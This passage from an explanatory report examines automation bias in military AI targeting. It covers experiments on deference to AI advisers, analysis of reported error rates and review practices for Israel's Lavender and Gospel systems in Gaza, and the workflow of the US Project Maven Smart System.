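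The robot's appearance had little effect. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen. Online volunteers deferred to the advice in 68 percent of disagreements when it came from an animated humanoid and in 65 percent when it came in a plain text box. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as a sign that the volunteers took the simulated killing seriously.

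### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defense. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to look.

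In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, those who had got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, while those who had got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time. Telling people that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised switching by less than two percentage points. People followed a human analyst slightly more often than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but they followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in testing.

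A switch can correct a mistake, so it is not necessarily a sign of over-trust. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The survey is therefore better evidence of who is willing to rely on a machine than of who relies on it too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed only the five easier rounds, in which the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to determine the answer.

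When the AI advised them, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the young civilians in 9.0 percent. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The advice caused these errors, since each person had first given a different answer. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference for the young civilians.

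The three researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of rounds, and call this "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. Judging by their totals, much of it appears not to have been aversion. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds (236 × 5), and the AI advised them in about 44 percent of all rounds, which implies about 520 easier rounds with advice. The percentages are shares of 516 rounds, so they must cover nearly every round with AI advice, including those in which the AI confirmed the cadet's existing answer.

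If the advice was right in half of these rounds, about 258 rounds had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. They had been right 77 percent of the time during practice. At that rate, in about 200 of the 229 "rejections" the cadets would already have been right and had no reason to change. They refused a real correction in perhaps 30 rounds and accepted one in roughly 30.

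Even those refusals were not a mistake on average. The adviser was right half the time and the cadets three times in four, so a cadet who always ignored it would have done better than one who always obeyed it.

### Soldiers who preferred a human analyst

The best evidence of under-trust comes from people more like those who approve real strikes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The team copied the interface and functions of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting, and tested how the replica affected decisions about strikes.

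*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

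The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It does not show that they trusted the system too little, because that depends on how reliable the system was. The researchers compared approval of a machine's targets with approval of an analyst's, and a person can approve fewer of the machine's targets while still approving far too many from both sources.

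The setting may also have encouraged caution. In the comments on Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, one reader wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Another noted that, according to the paper, people who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If so, survey approval rates may not reliably predict those in a unit that has just lost people.

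Australian researchers found neither over-trust nor under-trust in a 2024 experiment. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants choose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without commercial software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. The labels had no significant effect on their choices, for better or worse, at least in simple situations where people felt sure of what they could see. The Australian Army Research Centre cautions that it would be "too hasty" to conclude that such tools will have no effect in a real battle.

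*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that people advised by a robot often questioned whether it understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot's advice blindly, but people seldom describe themselves that way, so their written explanations are weaker evidence than a record of their decisions before and after the advice.

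These results conflict less than they seem to, because in each case people relied on the machine more when their own evidence was weaker. Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory of an image seen for less than a second, and they deferred to the robot. The Australian participants could see the scene for themselves and ignored the labels. In the aircraft survey, people who had done badly in practice switched more than people who had done well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little more than a symbol to go by, so its situation was much closer to that of Holbrook's volunteers than to that of the Australians.

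### What time pressure changes

If wartime tempo causes over-trust, people should accept more wrong advice when they have less time. No experiment described here varied the time while keeping the advice and the evidence the same. Switching rose by three or four percentage points in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and were harder in other ways, so the increase may have had little to do with time pressure.

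In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly MIT students, to assign missiles to missions on a computer. Participants could do this by hand or use software that produced a complete plan. Its plans always met the absolute requirements, such as the right type of warhead, but were usually not the best available.

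Each participant did the task twice, with five minutes each time. In one version, an order arrived after three and a half minutes that made the least important missions the most important, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The order doubled the odds of heavier use of the software (95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.16 to 3.42), but scores did not differ significantly between the two versions.

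Time pressure increased reliance on the algorithm, but this was not clearly over-reliance. The best score under pressure came from someone who trusted the algorithm, accepted its plan as good enough and then improved one pair of assignments. Other participants refused to use software they did not understand and the researchers had described as imperfect, and they seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed. Several said afterward that they should have used it but had been too rushed to think of it. Time pressure can lead to under-use as well as over-use, although 16 people are too few to show how often.

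Holbrook's experiments show that time pressure is not the only problem. The volunteers could think for as long as they liked, but the symbol they needed was no longer on the screen, so they had nothing further to check.

### Training, explanations and making people commit first

The cadets were more skeptical of AI than the young civilians, which looks like a success for training, since West Point teaches all cadets about AI and its military uses. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the civilians those who agreed led by 27 points.

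But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent, and they answered in 2025, three years after the civilians. The difference remained after controlling for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so skill alone is unlikely to explain it. Some of it could still come from the kind of person who chooses an army career.

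A little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. The differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. Still, if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on what a targeting system can do could raise their reliance on it without teaching them when to doubt it.

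Kahn and colleagues conclude from the design of airliner cockpits that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. They recommend that users meet a standard for understanding their system.

The effect of explanations is harder to judge. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about a recommendation closed the gap between the machine and the human analysts, and the three researchers say that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. That is a benefit if the machine's recommendations are good. To show that an explanation improves judgment, researchers would have to find that it makes people reject more wrong recommendations as well as accept more right ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that some explanations, including simplistic ones, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

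Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of meal planning in which such measures reduced over-trust, and suggest requiring a period of deliberation first or giving the advice only on request. Their own results suggest that this may not be enough, because every volunteer committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and they still changed most of the answers it disagreed with. Recording the first answer would at least let a commander see how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

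Removing the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did, is the most reliable way to prevent people from following a wrong one, but it also gives up the speed that was the aid's main benefit. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that systems show information without advising an action unless the advice is perfectly reliable. A missile crew may not have enough time to work that way, but an analyst checking a building usually does.

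### From volunteers to trained crews

Experiments on civilian volunteers probably overstate some kinds of over-trust. The volunteers had little skill to weigh against the advice, nobody would hold them responsible for a mistake, and nobody died. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats and was not particularly stressful. The cadets' lower error rate and the Israeli personnel's caution also suggest an overestimate.

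In other ways the experiments understate the danger. The machines in the Holbrook and aircraft experiments were wrong about half the time, and participants used them for only minutes. Real systems are usually right, and crews use them for years. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also learned a doctrine of trusting the system, while the volunteers were given only a sentence or two about how much testing their adviser had undergone. A survey of individuals also doesn't capture what happens in a command post, where one person's acceptance of a track gives another person a reason to believe it.

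Researchers plant frequent errors because rare ones take many trials to study. If a machine is wrong once in 50 recommendations, an operator who judges 100 targets will see only about two errors, and a study would need 30 such operators to collect 60. Serving crews are hard to recruit in such numbers, but they already train for many hours on simulators. An armed force could insert rare errors into that training and compare the results with those of crews who see the same tracks without the computer's label. This would measure over-trust among serving crews at the error rates that matter in war.

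## Lavender and the Gospel: target lists in Gaza

Unlike experimenters, armed forces rarely know how often a machine's advice is wrong. But Israeli intelligence officers said their army had such a figure for the software that picked out people to kill in Gaza during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. About one name in ten was wrong, they said. The officers spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israelis and Palestinians, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, advised against jumping to conclusions because the IDF had given nobody independent access to the software.

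### What each system does

+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described the Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, as a system that processes surveillance data and recommends places to bomb. These included the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, even junior ones. A person looked over the targets before each attack but, in one former officer's words, "need not spend a lot of time on them".

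Lavender lists people as potential targets. According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (April 2024), which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, the system draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The military trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of such features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

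Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the likely method as "positive unlabeled learning", based on a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The method learns from suspected militants and many people whose status nobody has established, whereas an ordinary classifier would learn from labeled examples of both militants and civilians. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, the developers cannot directly count how many civilians get high scores, so someone has to check a sample of the results by hand.

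"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track marked people by their phones and alert an officer when they enter their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm its technical details. The officers said the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

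These tools removed a limit on how fast Israel could bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The totals that +972 Magazine collected for Israel's wars in Gaza give these daily rates:

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
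| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value within three weeks. In 2023 Israel struck at two to four times those rates for five weeks, partly because software proposed more targets and partly because the army now considered many more people and buildings worth bombing.

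### Twenty seconds per name

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill a person at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find their address and work out when they were there. The officers called this "incrimination", and it was manageable when the targets were a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the armed wings, whatever their rank, as a target who could be killed at home. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people.

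The officers said the army required one check on junior targets before an attack on the house, to confirm that the marked person was a man. Neither armed wing had women in its ranks, so a woman on the list meant the machine had made a mistake. An officer could check the person's sex by listening to a voice on the phone. One senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. A separate step compared the number of civilians likely to die with a fixed limit.

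At that speed, the whole list needed

$$37{,}000 \times 20\ \text{seconds} = 740{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 206\ \text{hours}$$

of review, or about five working weeks for one person. An hour on each name would have taken 37,000 hours. That is the equivalent of some 460 analysts working eight hours a day for ten days, a heavy demand but not an absurd one for an army that had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets.

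The 206-hour figure is an illustration, because nobody has reported how many of the 37,000 names reached this stage. The 20 seconds comes from B. alone, describing his own practice, while several sources described the check that a target was male. B.'s account also suggests that the length of the queue was not why he took only 20 seconds, since 60 targets a day at that speed take 20 minutes. The check was short because the procedure required so little of him, which he acknowledged by calling himself "a stamp of approval".

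This kind of check removes few errors. If a fifth of the wrongly marked people were women, rejecting them all would lower a 10 percent error rate only to about 8 percent. The check could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, in which a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Lavender linked the phone to the militant, the officer heard a man's voice on it, and the tracking program followed it to a house. All these steps depended on the same phone, so their results could be consistent and still identify the wrong person, much as two Patriot batteries both reported a missile that did not exist.

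The army could also have used the check to estimate roughly how many men Lavender had wrongly marked, since every woman on the list was a known error. The estimate would probably have been too low, because Lavender sometimes mistook police officers and civil defense workers for militants, and they are likely to be mostly men. But a rising share of women would have been a sign that the list was getting worse. No public account mentions anyone counting the women.

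### Where the 90 percent figure came from

The army at first used Lavender only as an aid. According to the officers, intelligence personnel then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to rely on Lavender's lists. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat its selections almost as orders and did not have to look at the intelligence behind them.

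The accounts do not give the name or rank of the person who gave this approval. The Israeli news site Ynet, summarizing the investigation, attributed the 90 percent conclusion to "the intelligence unit" and the approval to the IDF.

This test was better than nothing, and in one respect better than what Patriot crews had in 2003, when nobody could tell them what share of missile symbols were false. A random sample of the machine's selections measures the share that are false, which is the same quantity the false-alarm formula gives. If the sample had 300 names and 270 were right, the true accuracy at that time was probably between 86 and 93 percent. For a list of 37,000, a 10 percent error rate means 3,700 people wrongly marked, and sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of about 2,600 to 5,200.

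Lavender could wrongly mark 3,700 people even if it very rarely misjudged any one civilian, because militants are a small minority in Gaza. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members there, or 1.3 percent of the population. Wrongly marking 3,700 of the remaining 2.27 million people would mean misjudging only about one in 600 of them.

The larger doubts concern what the checkers counted as correct. They tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed its police, whereas the army's stated aim was to find members of the armed wings. They presumably judged each name from the army's own intelligence files, so they could have counted an error in those files as correct. The sample also covered only one moment in October 2023. The army had ordered everyone in northern Gaza to leave on 13 October, and people were losing phones, lending them and moving house.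 If Lavender used the features described in the commander's book, a great many civilians were beginning to match its profile of a militant.

The 37,000 and 90 percent figures are also hard to reconcile. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, more than the estimated membership of Hamas. Lavender covered Islamic Jihad too, which may make up the difference, but only if the software found almost every militant in Gaza. More likely, the list was less than 90 percent accurate by the strict definition, or the 90 percent came from a shorter list. B. called 37,000 the peak and said the number changed all the time.

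### Lower thresholds and looser definitions

An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another. People just below the threshold resemble known militants less than people above it do, so lowering the threshold adds names that are more likely to be wrong than those already on the list.

Lowering Lavender's threshold can raise its error rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. At a high threshold, Lavender marks 20,000 people, of whom 90 percent are militants, so 2,000 are errors. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, of whom 70 percent are militants, which adds 5,100 errors. The full list of 37,000 now has 7,100 errors, a rate of 19 percent. An officer who still quotes "90 percent accurate" is wrong about the full list and further off for the added names. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders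 shouted at the officers for more.

The definition of a militant affects whom Lavender selects. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers, whom he did not regard as militants. Their phone habits are those of civilians with public jobs, so a machine trained on them will select more such people. B. recalled that at times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

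The definition also determines how testers grade the results. If they count police officers as Hamas operatives, marking one is graded as correct, and the reported accuracy stays high even as civilians are added to the list. For example, if 33,300 of the 37,000 names pass the test of affiliation but a fifth of those people have no part in the armed wings, only 26,640 are militants. The reported error rate would still be 10 percent, but 28 percent of the people on the list would not be militants.

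One source asked whether a person counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the group without a salary or belonged to it years ago. More computing cannot settle that question. The laws of war permit attacks on members of an organized armed group and on people directly participating in hostilities, and the software's classifications can match that standard only as closely as the labels its developers gave it.

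### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF responded in April 2024 with a statement, reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that being in it does not make a person eligible for attack. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

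The IDF (2024) sets out the procedure in a longer explanation, published in June of that year and last updated in October 2026. A trained analyst must identify every target and examine the basis of any suggestion from the software. An authorized intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that particular attack. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to look into, and neither tool may be the sole basis for a target.

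| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A machine-learning system that scores people | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Who identifies a junior militant | In effect Lavender, from about two weeks into the war | A trained analyst, with an intelligence officer's approval |
| What the analyst checks | That the person is male | Whether the person meets the legal definition of a target |
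| How the army weighs civilian deaths | A fixed limit for all junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike |

The accounts conflict partly because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what people did. Both can be accurate if units ignored the procedures or commanders relaxed them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also found the two accounts partly consistent. In both, software first gathers and sorts data, but they differ over how much vetting follows.

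The statement about prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In the 2023 presentation at Tel Aviv University, an officer of Unit 8200 described software that rates people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, though he also stressed that people make the decisions. Either the army had stopped using that tool, or it does not count a score as a prediction, or the denial is wrong. The denial that the Gospel generates targets is also hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement of 2 November 2023, which credited the system with helping "to produce targets at a fast pace". The difference may be in the meaning of "target", which the IDF now reserves for something an analyst has confirmed, while in 2023 its spokesman and Kochavi used the word for the machine's output.

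The IDF also argues that the tools protect civilians. It told the Washington Post, in a statement the NZ Herald carried, that they had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". That could be true when analysts use the software to study a commander's home for days. To show that it is true of the lists of junior militants, the IDF would have to publish error rates with and without the software, and it has published neither.

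### What later reporting confirmed, corrected and left open

The most important check on the story was a December 2024 New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reported that, according to three officers, some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm someone as a militant. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

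In the same investigation, at least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. In some units, officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing him talk on the phone about his part in Hamas's armed wing. This is a far better test than listening for a man's voice, because a militant's brother who had borrowed the phone would probably fail it. These units' practice also shows that a fuller check was possible in the same army during the same weeks.

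The Times's description of Lavender itself was closer to the IDF's. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, and Kingsley does not mention scores from 1 to 100. The two descriptions would be consistent if the software stored its scores with the names in a database, but that is a guess. Six officers said the databases sometimes held outdated information, which supports the complaint about phones that had changed hands.

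The Times also found documentary evidence of an order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, that let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The +972 sources had given the limit as 15 or 20. Eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days, and five said commanders encouraged many of those searching for new targets to propose a certain number every day. A senior officer defended the changes, saying that Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion from other fronts.

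Scholarship from 2025 mostly built on this reporting. Sylvia (2025) describes the Gospel as a tool for fixed targets and Lavender as an aid in drawing up profiles of people, which the military then analyzes before any strike. This description leaves open how long the human analysis lasts, which the officers and the IDF dispute.

Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender investigation, explained his methods in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast interview from about two years into the war. He wants at least three sources for a serious claim that rests on testimony alone, and often has four or five. Israel's military censor reviews such articles and can delete passages, but its approval does not confirm that the rest is accurate. Abraham pointed to later confirmation by the Times and the Washington Post. Their reporting supports his, but because all the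 outlets used anonymous sources, a reader can't rule out that some of the same officers spoke to more than one.

It is unclear how long the practice lasted. Abraham said in the interview that checking that the target was a man was the only form of supervision for many months. But one of his sources, E., had said in 2024 that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped to save bombs. If E. was right, the mass bombing ended at about the time the army is supposed to have approved reliance on Lavender. Another source said the whole Lavender list went into the tracking programs some weeks into the war, when ground troops had entered Gaza. These officers may have served in different units, which would explain the disagreement.

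The largest gap in the evidence is how many people Israel killed because Lavender marked them. The 37,000 figure is the number of names marked, not the number of people killed, and some of those people may already have been on older lists. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, judged that the tools had served speed more than accuracy, but acknowledged that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

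### Over-trust and accepted error

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado over-trusted their computer because they believed its label, whereas the Israeli officers describe an army that knew its system made mistakes and used it anyway. They say the army measured the error rate, found it to be about 10 percent and accepted it for junior militants. "Mistakes were treated statistically", one source said. Another, who defended the practice, said that in war there is no time to investigate every target, so one accepts the margin of error and the risk of "attacking by mistake".

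Several critics also held people responsible. Omand told The National that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the technology problematic but stressed that its use came down to human decisions. On 9 October 2023, before the reported approval of Lavender, the army's spokesman had said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

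Some arithmetic shows how much the choice of rules mattered. Let *e* be the share of strikes aimed at someone who is not a militant, and *c* the average number of other people, all civilians, who die in each strike. If the marked person is always at home and always killed, then

$$\text{civilian deaths per militant killed} = \frac{c+e}{1-e}$$

If each strike kills five civilians besides the target and 10 percent of targets are misidentified, 5.7 civilians die for each militant killed. Eliminating the errors would lower that figure only to 5, while halving the other civilian deaths to 2.5 per strike would lower it to 2.9 at the same error rate. The permitted number of civilian deaths therefore mattered more than the accuracy of the list, unless the list was much worse than reported. Even at a 30 percent error rate, the figure rises only to 7.6.

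Identification errors also matter because, when the marked man is not a militant, everyone in the house dies for no military purpose, and no permitted number of civilian deaths can justify the attack. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian. An army would struggle to claim that it took all feasible precautions if it knew one name in ten was wrong and could have found some of the errors by listening to a few more calls. Once the army has measured the error rate, its commanders can't plead ignorance.

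B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger probably do distort judgment, and nobody has published the error rate of the old manual process, which may have got worse as thousands of names went through it. But this argument supports only using the software to draw up the list, not a 20-second review, because a second analyst with other evidence could have removed some errors, whether the software or a person had made them.

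B.'s preference may also be unusual, because military personnel in the Israeli experiments described earlier were readier to act on a human analyst's information than on a machine's. This fits better with officers accepting the lists because policy told them to than because they were naturally inclined to believe them. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments did not reproduce the pressure of October 2023.

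Over-trust probably entered when officers lowered the threshold but still thought of the list as 90 percent accurate, a figure that no longer applied. It probably also entered when people took "affiliated with Hamas" to mean "fighter", or assumed that a phone was still with its owner. B. said "it has proven itself", but a sample of several hundred names could support that only for lists drawn up in the same way. An army that knowingly accepts a 10 percent error rate can have an actual rate of 20 or 30 percent without knowing it.

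A commander could have discovered this only by looking at the results. According to 11 officers involved in choosing targets, the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterward. Kingsley reports that officers could therefore hardly judge their model for estimating how many civilians were in a building. The lack of counts would have made it just as hard to learn whether the man on the list had been a militant, or had been there at all. In mid-November 2023 the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

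## Project Maven and the speed of American targeting

Project Maven, the US military's main AI targeting program, began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work approved using software to search drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan. American drones there had recorded more video than analysts could watch. Most of what the public knows about the project comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). In a review of the book titled *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the program has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Kraus also warns that Manson's interviewees may have given a curated version of events, though much of what they said about the early years is unflattering.

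### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, won Work over with a demonstration. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Work wanted software in the field by the end of 2017, and in December the team took it to Somalia, where US special forces were fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. The operators found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

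Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, an early supplier, declined to renew its contract after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. Palantir built the program's best-known product, now called the Maven Smart System, which shows users the detections together with maps and other intelligence. Pentagon officials at first presented the program as an intelligence tool, but *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, says Maven's founders always meant it to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

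In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing Maven for targeting, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the corps used it to find targets for the Ukrainians. The corps called these targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. It gave Ukraine 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

The Maven Smart System has since replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, a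 period that included the Iran war.

### One target, from image to launcher

One evening in the summer of 2020, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina reviewed satellite images that an AI program had scanned. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which quotes a Bloomberg report, the program flagged a decommissioned tank as a target for the soldiers to confirm. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck that fires guided rockets. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* calls this the Army's first AI-enabled artillery strike.

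A target takes a similar path through the current system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reconstructs that path from demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

1. **Sensor data.** The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 Central Command's version had 179 sources.
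2. **Detection.** Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around an object and labels it. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.
3. **Nomination.** A user selects the object as a possible target, and the request goes up the chain of command.
4. **Weapon pairing.** An algorithm ranks the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a user picks one.
5. **Approval.** Someone with the authority to do so approves the strike, and a user orders it from the same screen. Sensors then watch the result.

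People therefore confirm the label, choose the target and the weapon, and approve the attack. According to Wikipedia, the kill chain has six steps (identify, locate, filter for lawful targets, prioritize, assign to a unit and fire), and Maven can perform four of them. The other two are probably filtering for lawful targets and firing, since American officials insist that people make those decisions.

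A yellow box can correctly classify an object as a truck or a building without showing who is driving the truck or what the building is used for. The tank in North Carolina was an easy case because a commander can learn most of what they need to know from a tank's shape. To learn how a building is used, they have to rely on the other sources on the map, which may be out of date.

Before the Smart System, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine programs, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of the 18th Airborne Corps, describes the manual process as riddled with potential for errors. Joining the steps prevents errors in copying coordinates, but it may also remove a few occasions for another person to look at the target.

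### What the language models do

The image software labels objects, and large language models analyze the results. Palantir supplied these models in the Smart System through a partnership with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in 2026 over the terms of use, and the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that analysts can ask the models in ordinary language about an enemy's intentions, request possible courses of action, and have them search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

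An anonymous official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said the daily capacity was about 1,000 targets without language models and 5,000 with them.

Mistakes at this stage are probably harder to catch. An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture beneath it in a second or two. But a model draws a pattern from thousands of detections, so checking the pattern properly would mean redoing much of the work the model saved.

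### How often the labels are right

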